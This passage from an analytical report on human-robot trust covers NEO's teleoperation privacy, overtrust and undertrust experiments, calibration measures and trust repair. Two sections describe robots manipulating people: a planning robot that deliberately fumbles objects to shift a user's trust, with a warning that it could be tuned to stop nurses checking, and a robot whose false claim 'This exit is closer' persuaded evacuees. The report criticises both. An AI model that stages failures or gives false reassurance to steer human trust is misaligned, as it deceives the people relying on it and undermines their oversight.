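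A prototype's failures in 2025 don't show what the robots customers receive can do. Buyers would need a list of chores to know that, but OODA Loop noted in its report on the planned 2026 launch that 1X had not said which functions would work without human help.

Owners get better information about who is in control. SMARTmania reports that an expert can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled, and only after the owner approves the connection by voice or phone. While the expert is connected, rings of light on the sides of NEO's head change colour. Owners can also mark rooms that the robot must not enter, and 1X promises to blur people in the expert's view.

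The coloured rings show the owner that someone is connected, but not whether that person is steering the arm or only watching. They also don't show what NEO will do next or how well it can do it. Refusing a session keeps the expert out, but the owner still needs a way to stop an arm that is already moving, whoever is controlling it.

Users may also confuse being recorded with being watched. Børnich said early buyers would have to agree to let operators see into their homes, so that the company could collect training data. 1X later said owners could opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. But an expert who guides the robot around a kitchen still has to look through its cameras, even if the owner has opted out and might reasonably think that nobody can see in.

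### People who never agreed to meet a robot

Suppose a friend visits NEO's owner during an expert session. The owner chose the time, gave the expert access and knows what the coloured rings mean, but the friend hasn't agreed to anything and may think the rings are decoration. Even if the software blurs the friend's face, it won't hide a letter she has left on the table. The owner can tell her about the expert, but a hospital can't brief every visitor who walks past a delivery robot.

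Bystanders have also lost signals they once relied on. In Robohub's *Can I trust my robot?* (2016), the space roboticist Riccardo Bevilacqua describes walking along a Californian road where companies were testing driverless cars. He had always used eye contact with the driver to tell whether a car was going to stop at a crossing, and he wondered how he would tell with a driverless one.

A bystander, such as a visitor in a hospital corridor, mainly needs to know whether the robot will wait for her, whether anyone can see her through it, and how to stop it. Designers can't assume that she has read a manual, so a sign that reads "A person is watching through this camera" is better than a coloured light. They can test the sign by showing it to people who have never seen the robot and asking what it means. Wortham and colleagues' experiments are useful here because their participants had no training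 with R5. However, those participants had agreed to sit and watch the robot for several minutes, while a visitor hurrying to a ward may look at one for only two seconds.

Anyone near a robot should be able to stop it, but this means a bored child could stop a robot that is carrying an urgent blood sample. A hospital could have the stop button also alert a supervisor, who could check that the corridor was clear and restart the robot. The button should not let a passer-by open the robot's drawer or choose a new destination.

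## Do people trust robots too much?

In several well-known experiments, people did what a robot told them even after it had made mistakes or when they suspected it might be dangerous. It is harder to show that they did so because they trusted the robot too much. In other experiments, many people gave up on a robot after a single failure.

### Overtrust as a misjudged risk

In 2018, Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard proposed that a person who overtrusts a robot misunderstands the risk of an action because she underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues quote this account in *Overtrusting robots*.

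Suppose that it costs a nurse 1 unit of effort to check that a robot has delivered a blood sample, and that a lost sample costs 50. If checking always prevents the loss, she should rely on the robot without checking when:

Chance of failure × loss < cost of checking

If she believes the robot fails 1 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so relying on it looks right. If it really fails 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 5, and she should check. She would make the same mistake if she knew the true failure rate but valued a lost sample at only 5 instead of 50, because 0.1 × 5 is also 0.5.

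She can also make the opposite mistake by checking a robot that hardly ever fails. The table gives the average cost of each choice over 100 deliveries.

| | Robot fails 1% of the time | Robot fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse relies on it | 50 | 500 |
| Nurse checks every time | 100 | 100 |

Which error is worse depends on the cost of replacing what the robot carries. Here overtrust wastes 400 units and undertrust 50. If the robot were carrying something that cost 12 to replace, overtrust would waste 20 units and undertrust 88.

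People can misjudge how often a robot fails and still be right to rely on it. If a nurse thinks a robot's failure rate is 1 per cent and it is really 1.5 per cent, she is still right to use it. So an experimenter who only watches what people do can't tell whether they have misjudged the risk.

The experimenter also needs to know what else people could have done. Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, argues that a choice involves trust only if the person has an alternative whose outcome doesn't depend on the robot. The outcomes must also rank in this order:

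Relying on a robot that succeeds > not relying on it > relying on a robot that fails

By this definition, someone who follows a robot because there is no other way out of a building isn't showing trust. Ordinary people use the word more loosely. When 128 people read short stories about such choices, their answers matched the definition 93 per cent of the time for stories that met its conditions, but only 66 per cent of the time for stories that did not. Participants who say they "trusted" a robot may therefore not mean what the experimenters mean.

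### The evacuation experiment

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a staged fire. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a main experiment with 26 people and smaller follow-ups with others. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly students, did not know the purpose of the study. Each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Half of the 26 saw it navigate badly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and going round in circles.

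While the participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was waiting with its red lights on and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot.

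The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot after seeing its mistakes, so they tried more serious failures on 16 more people. In some cases the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others it made mistakes during the emergency, such as pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

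R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports Robinette's totals for all 42 participants. Thirty-seven followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the followers and all 5 of the others must have been in the follow-ups. These numbers are too small to show how often people would follow a robot after each kind of failure.

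According to *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), several participants said they followed the robot because its illuminated sign made it seem more legitimate. Others followed because they thought it knew more than they did.

The 26 participants may have had good reason to follow the robot. Its earlier mistakes made it inefficient, but it still reached the right room. The way back to the marked exit also led through the hallway that the experimenters had filled with smoke, so a different exit may have looked safer. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because participants could see no way out of it.

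The robot probably influenced where people went. Georgia Tech notes that in real emergencies people sometimes ignore nearby exits and head for a more familiar entrance, while these participants did the reverse. In a later experiment, described in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during what seemed to be another study, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. But following a robot that has given no sign of being faulty is not necessarily overtrust.

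### Failures in virtual buildings

Failure had a much larger effect in the same group's online experiments. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find the exit from a maze of virtual offices, and then from a second maze. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. An efficient robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds, while a failing one either took about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner far from the exit. The robot performed the same way in both rounds, but participants didn't know this.

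In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to "survive" a simulated emergency. The table shows, in percentages, what people who had used the robot in the first round did and said in the second.

| Second round | After an efficient robot | After a failing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus: used the robot again | 83 | 70 |
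| Bonus: said they trusted it | 80 | 40 |
| Emergency: used the robot again | 97 | About 50 |
| Emergency: said they trusted it | 90 | About 35 |

In the emergency, a single failure made about half the participants stop using the robot. In the bonus experiment, trust fell just as sharply, but many people still relied on a robot they said they didn't trust, and the difference in use between failing and efficient robots was not statistically significant.

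Twenty people used a failing robot again in the bonus experiment without saying that they trusted it. Wagner later said that these people thought the robot was better than no guidance at all, but their comments only slightly support this. Twelve said they were curious, and only two said that the robot did better than a person alone.

Using the robot again could be reasonable for a participant who thought its first failure was bad luck. According to the instructions, people typically earned about $1 with a good robot, nothing with a bad one and 50 cents without a robot. If a participant thought the robot had a probability *p* of guiding well, using it was worth *p* dollars on average, so it was the better choice whenever *p* was above 0.5.

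People can't adjust their trust after a robot fails if they don't recognise the failure. Six of those who used a failing robot again in the bonus experiment had not realised that it performed poorly. In a pilot study, a robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

The physical and virtual experiments differed in ways that could explain their different results. Online participants chose from a screen before the clock started, while people in the real building had to decide in front of a robot, with an alarm sounding. Online, the robot had also failed at the task participants now needed it for, and its failure had left them worse off. In the real building, its only failure was taking an indirect route to a meeting room, which hardly mattered.

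Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, copied the order of events in the real building in a simulation with 480 people. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, directly or by a roundabout route, and then an emergency began. In some conditions a crowd of simulated people ran in the opposite direction from the one the robot indicated. When the robot moved ahead and led the way, the share of participants who followed it was:

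| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd going the other way | 45% | 12% |

With about 60 people in each condition, the fall from 75 to 60 per cent could be due to chance, but the fall from 45 to 12 per cent is much too large for that. The robot's mistake seems to have mattered more when participants had someone else to follow. The way robots gave directions also made a large difference. When stationary robots pointed the way instead of one robot leading, only 27 per cent of participants followed the directions without a crowd present, even when the robots had made no mistake.

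### Odd requests and a locked dormitory

Robots can also ask people to do things that seem unwise. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking them to throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot.

The faults made people rate the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but did not substantially change whether they did what it asked. The kind of request did affect whether they complied, including whether they could undo its effects. When deciding whether to comply, participants seem to have responded to the size of the possible loss but not to the evidence that the robot was malfunctioning.

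Later accounts of this experiment disagree about which requests participants carried out. Aroyo and colleagues write that participants carried out most of them, even when this damaged property or leaked information. Booth and colleagues write that nobody carried out a request that breached digital privacy. The letters and the plant presumably did not belong to the participants, so a person who poured juice into the flower pot may have judged correctly that she had little to lose.

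Booth and colleagues tested people who had not agreed to take part in a study. They placed a small wheeled robot at the doors of two card-access Harvard dormitories, and a hidden operator made it ask passers-by to let it in or out. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be delivering for a fictional company, Robot Grub. The study included 108 people, alone or in groups, in 72 trials. Signs on the doors told residents not to let others in, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email warning about thieves who followed people inside.

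| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made people on their own about four times as likely to let the robot in. Without cookies, most people on their own did not help, and many said they didn't know what the robot was for. Groups were much more willing to let it in.

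People helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which someone mentioned that it might be a bomb, and in 29 of the other 57. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. According to the description of the method, interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why. The first question is more likely to make someone mention a remote danger.

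Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust. This is reasonable for security purposes, since the robot should not have been let in, but it doesn't show what the students believed. One student admitted that she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. People also hold doors for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a test in which undercover agents tried to follow airport staff into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. An airport in 1999 is very different from a dormitory, but the comparison gives no reason to think that people are especially careless with robots.

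In other experiments that Aroyo and colleagues review, people changed their answers to agree with a robot, gave it sensitive personal information and gambled money at its suggestion. Like the dormitory study, these experiments show that robots can influence people. They are evidence of overtrust only if complying was a bad choice and people complied because they misjudged the robot.

### Was it trust in the robot?

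People may comply with a robot for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. Those who followed the evacuation robot may have known that they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought that they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Its researchers raised these possibilities themselves, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

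People in a university study can reasonably trust the experimenters not to let them come to harm. This could explain the results of both the evacuation and orange juice studies. It can't explain the dormitory results, because the students there learned that they were in a study only after they had decided.

Politeness alone is not a strong enough motive for letting the robot in. It may feel rude to shut a door on a robot that says "please", but most lone students did so when the robot had no cookies. Politeness also seems an unlikely reason to walk through smoke, unless participants were already fairly sure that the smoke was harmless.

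Time pressure alone doesn't seem to explain why people comply with robots. Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" because an alarm leaves little time to think. But half the participants in the virtual emergency abandoned a robot that had failed, even with a countdown in front of them, and many people at the dormitory complied although there was no emergency. Time pressure may still have had an effect in the real building, since smoke is more frightening than a countdown on a screen.

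People may trust a robot too much because they lack an alternative. The simulated crowd shows how much another source of guidance can matter. But people in the real building had an alternative, because they had walked in through the marked doorway shortly before.

Participants may have reasonably believed that the building was safe, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. If a participant thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of a real fire, her expected loss from following the robot would be a twentieth of what it would be if she were sure the fire was real. She could then follow it even into a dark room without misjudging the risk.

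Asking people whether they trusted the robot doesn't establish whether trust led them to follow it. Wagner suggests that some participants report trust *because* they followed the robot, inferring their attitude from their own behaviour. At the dormitory, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38), but they also gave their ratings afterwards.

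Experimenters could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time in the evacuation.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the experimenters | Replace the robot with a cardboard arrow | People follow the arrow just as often |
| Politeness | Have the robot point the way and then switch itself off | Fewer people follow its directions |
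| Time pressure | Offer the same choice of exits without an alarm | Fewer people follow the robot |
| Lack of an alternative | Have someone leave by the marked exit | Fewer people follow the robot |
| Belief that the building is safe | Ask people, before revealing the purpose, how likely they thought a real fire was | Those who doubted the fire followed most often |

The experiment would also need a group with no guide, to show how many people use the back exit anyway, and a group with a human guide who made the same mistakes. If people followed the human just as readily, their overtrust would not be specific to robots. To test the expected-loss account directly, experimenters could ask half the participants beforehand how often they expected the robot to be wrong. They would ask only half because the question might make people more suspicious.

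These controls would be hard to implement. Nayyar and Wagner point out that physical evacuation experiments are difficult to run and typically require deception, which is why they used a simulation. Researchers also can't ethically expose people to a real fire, so some doubt about what participants believed will probably remain.

### Trusting too little

*Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) distinguishes *misuse*, which results from trusting a robot too much, from *disuse*, which results from trusting it too little. An example of disuse is a nurse who carries every sample herself even though the robot is reliable. Experiments on disuse attract less attention, perhaps because disuse wastes effort rather than putting people in danger.

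In Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment with shop shelves, letting the robot try gained points on average even when there were obstacles, while interrupting it gained none. Yet the researchers estimated that people with low trust interrupted more than half of the attempts with obstacles. Unless they could see a failure coming, they missed out on points by stepping in.

Some people also prefer to act for themselves. In the virtual bonus experiment, 5 of the 30 people whose robot had guided them efficiently chose not to use it in the second round. Three of them had no complaint but wanted to try the maze on their own. In the virtual emergency, about 30 per cent of participants refused the robot from the start, compared with 15 per cent in the bonus experiment. Many said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. Their refusal was not clearly undertrust, because they had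 no evidence yet about how good the robot was.

Losing trust after one error is not necessarily undertrust either. Suppose that 99 per cent of delivery robots are good and fail on 1 delivery in 100, while the other 1 per cent are defective and fail on 1 in 4. A nurse who doesn't know which kind she has should expect a failure rate of:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 1.24%

If a failure costs 50 and checking costs 1, as before, her expected loss is 0.62 and she should rely on the robot. Then it fails once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is defective rises from 1 per cent to:

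(0.01 × 0.25) ÷ 0.0124 = 20%

She should now expect a failure rate of about 5.8 per cent, and the expected loss is 2.9, so she should start checking. A single failure justifies changing her decision, even though the robot is still probably a good one.

Her trust should also recover. Each successful delivery makes it less likely that the robot is defective, and after seven in a row the expected failure rate falls below 2 per cent, the point at which she should stop checking. If she is still checking after fifty, she trusts the robot too little. The virtual experiments had only two rounds, so they could show people losing trust after a failure but not whether those people would have regained it at the right time.

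### When is each error more likely?

In an early meta-analysis of 11 articles, Hancock and colleagues found that people's trust in a robot was most strongly associated with the robot's performance (a correlation of 0.34), less with the task and environment, and least with the characteristics of the person. Their updated 2021 meta-analysis kept these three categories and identified further factors that influence trust.

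A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in trust (0.34² ≈ 0.12), so people could still often trust a bad robot or distrust a good one. Meta-analyses of this kind can't show which error is more common, because people might trust reliable robots more than unreliable ones and still trust all of them too much. To find a trust bias, researchers have to compare what people expect from a robot with what it does.

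Two studies from 2026 made this comparison, and neither found a bias in only one direction. Viewers in Nakajima's study seem to have both overestimated and underestimated what robots could do, and participants in Sheidlower and colleagues' study were poor at predicting success. However, participants in both studies were judging videos and had nothing at stake.

In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner still maintains that people "tend to overtrust robots". The evidence for this is strongest in staged emergencies with a physical robot. Elsewhere, whether people trust robots too much or too little seems to depend on the situation, but researchers have mostly studied the relevant conditions in separate experiments rather than comparing them directly.

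People seem more likely to trust a robot too much when they haven't noticed it fail, when it has an official label or a plausible errand, and when nobody nearby is doing anything different. They may also be more likely to do so when someone else would bear the loss. They seem more likely to trust a robot too little when they have seen it fail at the same task, are thinking about what they could lose, and can easily do the job themselves.

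One person could therefore trust a hospital robot too much while another trusts it too little. A visitor who has never seen the robot before might follow it through a door marked "staff only" because the robot seems to belong there. A nurse whose urgent sample it lost last winter might still carry every tube to the laboratory by hand, although it hasn't lost one since.

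## What keeps trust in line with a robot's reliability?

A campaign to increase nurses' trust in a delivery robot would help those who trust it too little but harm those who already trust it too much. A hospital needs staff to rely on the robot when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, and researchers can measure how often they do.

### Counting correct reliance

A hypothetical robot reads the labels on blood samples and proposes a destination for each. Of 100 proposals, 80 are right. A nurse can accept a proposal, or reject it and look up the destination herself. A sample goes to the wrong place if she accepts a wrong proposal, and she wastes time if she rejects a right one. The table compares three nurses.

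| | Wrong proposals accepted | Right proposals rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Accepts 72 right and 4 wrong proposals | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The second nurse accepts, on average, 80 per cent of the right proposals (64) and 80 per cent of the wrong ones (16). Her rate of acceptance matches the robot's reliability, and she might state that reliability correctly if an experimenter asked. Yet she makes 12 more errors than the nurse who accepts everything, because she doesn't know which proposals are wrong.

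A simple measure of calibration is therefore:

Correct reliance = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

The first two nurses score 0 (100 − 100 and 80 − 80). The third scores 70 percentage points (90 − 20), perhaps because she has noticed that the robot misreads smudged labels.

If a lost sample is as bad as ten unnecessary checks, the three nurses' errors are equivalent to 200, 176 and 48 unnecessary checks. A fourth nurse who rejected every proposal would make only 80, and so would do better than the first two nurses but worse than the third.

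Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, argue that designers should calibrate people's behaviour rather than their trust. They cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not change to match. Much research still relies on what people say about their trust. de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles and found that ten gave no definition of trust and nine measured it with questions written specifically for the study.

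### Helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones

An intervention can help people rely on a system correctly only if it gives them information that distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, or makes them use information they already have. Much of the best evidence comes from on-screen decision aids, not robots, so the effects may differ when a machine is moving and people have little time to respond.

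A confidence display can supply such information case by case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested one in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. An aid detected ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. The stall result is good evidence because it measures the pilots' behavior rather than their opinions of the aid.

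The display has to be informative, though. If the robot with the blood samples showed low confidence in 15 of its 20 wrong proposals and 8 of its 80 right ones, a nurse who checked only those 23 would make 13 errors. If it showed high confidence in everything, as an overconfident language model might, she would check none and make 20 errors again.

Explanations have a weaker record. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot explained its decisions, for example by giving the probability that a building contained dangerous chemicals. The explanations raised trust among people who had a reliable robot but did not improve performance. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested correct reliance more directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by giving people advice from an AI program. Adding explanations made people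 more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. An explanation is more useful if someone can check it. If the robot says "Ward 6, because the label says 6" and the nurse can see a 9, she knows to correct it.

Admitting limits beforehand can also backfire. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. After seeing it make mistakes, people distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. But people who heard the explanation also relied on the detector more when that wasn't warranted. The explanation made its mistakes seem understandable without showing people which answers were wrong. A nurse would learn more from a robot that says "I often misread smudged labels" than from one that says "I sometimes make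 mistakes".

People can also learn from failures in training. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Participants still often checked incompletely, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked too little. The experiment supports failure training as a way to make people check more, but it had too few participants to estimate well how many wrong diagnoses the training would stop them from accepting.

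The last method is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, so that they notice when they disagree with it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this as one of three designs meant to make people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Together, the three designs made people accept fewer wrong suggestions than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. The study doesn't show how much deciding first helped by itself. Deciding first would also take time on every decision, including the 80 where the robot was right. A nurse might reasonably do it only for the few samples whose loss would mean another operation.

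### When failures happen and when trust changes

A robot's reliability can change during use, for example when someone knocks its camera, but all these experiments treat reliability as roughly constant. Munjal Desai and colleagues studied such changes with a robot that travelled through a course of boxes. The boxes had labels with directions such as "turn right", which participants could read through the robot's camera. In automatic mode the robot appeared to follow QR codes, and its failures looked like misreadings of them. Participants could choose each direction themselves or let the robot drive.

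Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made the robot unreliable during different parts of the run. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. Trust was tied more closely to people's own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a poor basis for calibrating trust, since how well someone steers does little to predict whether the robot will read the next code.

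In questionnaires after the run, trust had fallen most when the robot's reliability dropped in the middle or near the end. Early drops also reduced trust at the time, but the loss did not show up in the final questionnaire. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) detected it by having participants press buttons during the run to record rises and falls in their trust. Trust also had inertia: it lagged behind changes in the robot. A hospital that surveyed its nurses only at the end of a shift could therefore miss a period in the morning when they had stopped using a robot even though it was working again.

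The 2013 experiment also tested feedback about the robot's confidence. According to Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans*, the feedback helped the 16 participants divide control between themselves and the robot better, but they had more work to do and switched modes more often. They reported no difference in trust, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown that the feedback had any effect.

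A summary of the whole project on Grantome, a database of research grants, instead claims that feedback can improve trust. The two accounts conflict, and 16 people are too few to settle the matter. More worryingly, the summary also reports that people trusted the robot more when the researchers made them less aware of its situation.

### Apologies, promises and evidence

Designers often try to repair trust after a failure by having the robot apologise, promise to do better or explain itself. Robinette, Howard and Wagner compared these methods in a simulated office in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. Then a fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another about as far away. When the robot did not try to repair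 trust, 71 per cent of participants followed it if it had taken the direct route, compared with 24 per cent if it had taken the roundabout one.

An apology or a promise right after the roundabout route did not significantly change how many people followed the robot in the emergency. During the emergency, when people were deciding whether to follow, an apology, a promise or the statement "This exit is closer" each raised the share who followed to about the level of the efficient robot. An empty speech bubble did not significantly help, so the words themselves seem to have mattered, not just the attention they attracted.

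The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. A promise worked significantly better during the emergency than after the failure, but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance. The promises also differed in wording. The one made after the failure was about "next time", while the one made during the emergency was about "this time", a more definite commitment. The researchers also excluded about 131 people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. People who saw no message could not fail this check, so the groups that received an apology or promise were probably more attentive than the control groups.

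Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address its mistake until a person next has to decide whether to trust it. This is risky as general advice, because someone may need to know about the failure at once. A robot that has left a sample in the wrong ward should report it immediately, and can repeat whatever is relevant when the nurse next loads its drawer.

None of these messages made the robot a better guide. "This exit is closer" was false, since both exits were about the same distance away, and participants had no time to check. They came to no harm because the robot was pointing to a real exit. If it had been pointing to a locked door, the same messages would probably have persuaded people to go there too. A designer who looks only for the most persuasive wording will therefore find wording that also makes people trust a broken robot. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo,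 2019) found that the success of a repair depends on both the robot's strategy and how it frames the failure, and discusses the ethics of choosing that framing.

Repair restores trust without restoring reliability whenever a good robot and a bad one would give the same message. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

Odds that it is defective after a message = odds before × P(message | defective) ÷ P(message | good)

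After its first failure, the nurse's robot had a 20 per cent chance of being defective. If every robot of that model apologises after every failure, the two probabilities on the right are equal and their ratio is 1, so she should still put the chance at 20 per cent after an apology. Suppose a technician then runs a test that 95 per cent of good robots and 10 per cent of defective ones pass. If the robot passes, the odds of a defect fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.026. Its expected failure rate drops from 5.8 to about 1.6 per cent, which is low enough to justify trusting it without checking every delivery.

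Seeing a robot succeed after a failure can also restore people's trust, even without an apology. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet, which gave a score from −5 to 5. After a failure of any type, two videos of successes were enough to restore people's belief in the robot.

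The drop in people's belief had little to do with how badly the robot had misunderstood its task. The average score fell by 3.4 points when the gripper failed to pick up the bottle and by 2.5 when the arm froze. It hardly changed when the arm smoothly threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, partly because 42 per cent of viewers thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the failures differed in their effect was weak overall and narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. But if the pattern is real, people lose more trust when a robot is clumsy than when it smoothly does the wrong thing. That would be dangerous with learned models that move a robot smoothly towards the wrong object.

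Two successes are also very little evidence. A robot that works 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row, and one that works 80 per cent of the time has a 33 per cent chance, so even five successes barely distinguish them. People usually judge a robot sooner than that. In the virtual-reality experiment in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

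### Robots that estimate trust

Instead of using the same message for everyone, a robot can estimate how much a particular person trusts it and adapt, as Mangalindan and colleagues' shop-shelf robot did when deciding whether to ask for help. Near obstacles, people with high trust let that robot continue 94 per cent of the time and people with low trust 43 per cent. If the robot starts by giving high trust a probability of 50 per cent and the person lets it continue, the new probability is:

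(0.5 × 0.94) ÷ (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.43) = 69%

If she interrupts, it falls to about 10 per cent. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) went further and had a robot plan how its actions would change a person's trust. It used a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which a program chooses a series of actions without being able to observe part of the situation, here the person's trust. The researchers tested the method on a table-clearing task, with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot.

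The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first. It also sometimes failed on purpose, because its program calculated that changing the person's trust would improve the team's performance in the long run. For example, if someone trusts the robot with a wine glass that it is likely to drop, the robot might first fumble a plastic bottle so that she takes the glass herself.

She would then make a better decision about the glass, but because she wrongly believes that the robot can't handle bottles. She also can't learn from its record any more, since some of its failures are staged. The team's score may rise while her understanding gets worse, so a high score doesn't prove that trust is calibrated.

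The risk grows if the designers' aim differs from the user's. In this experiment, the robot worked towards the team's performance. A company paid per delivery could set the same program to maximise the number of deliveries people leave to the robot, and the robot might then learn which actions make nurses stop checking. Starting with easy objects would serve both aims, so someone watching the robot could not tell which aim it was programmed for.

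The estimate of trust may also be wrong. A person who doesn't interrupt a robot may be busy rather than trusting, and Lewis and colleagues note that people rely too much on automation when their workload is high. She may also doubt that she could do better herself. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) therefore modelled trust and self-confidence together in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, using data from 340 people, but they have yet to use the model to calibrate both, which they left to future work.

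Designers could avoid most of the deception by letting the robot adapt what it tells people and when it asks for help, but not letting it stage evidence of its ability. Saying "I drop about one glass in four" would have the same effect as fumbling the bottle on purpose, and it would be honest if the figure is right. Designers should also tell users that the robot is estimating their trust, and compare how often people rely on the robot correctly with this feature on and off.

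### Higher trust without a measure of calibration

A robot can raise people's trust by being encouraging, even if it has no model of that trust. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved a mystery about a missing laboratory robot with help from Misty II, a small mobile robot that talked with them without a hidden operator. One version of the robot did little more than answer questions. The other responded to signs of frustration or hesitation, offered help unasked and said things like "we can reason through this together".

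The analysis included 24 of the 29 participants, leaving out five whose speech the robot could not understand well enough. On one questionnaire, average trust was 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On another, it was 77 and 59. Overall accuracy on the tasks was 66 per cent with the responsive robot and 60 per cent with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Heron and Lau included all 29 participants, the effect on trust shrank by about half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

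The researchers found higher trust but did not measure whether it was better calibrated, which would have meant counting how often people accepted the robot's right answers and rejected its wrong ones. The robot did make some mistakes, such as sometimes treating "orange hair" as different from "red hair", and the researchers could have recorded whether participants noticed and asked again.

Some of the extra trust in the responsive robot may have been deserved, so the result doesn't show that people trusted it too much. It gave helpful guidance in 84 per cent of exchanges, compared with 68 per cent for the neutral version, and made fewer unhelpful contributions. On the puzzle that required the robot's help, 9 of 14 people succeeded with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one, a suggestive but not statistically significant difference. But trust rose with the robot's expressions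 of empathy, which don't guarantee that its guidance is correct, and was not significantly related to how well people did.

### Supporting what people depend on

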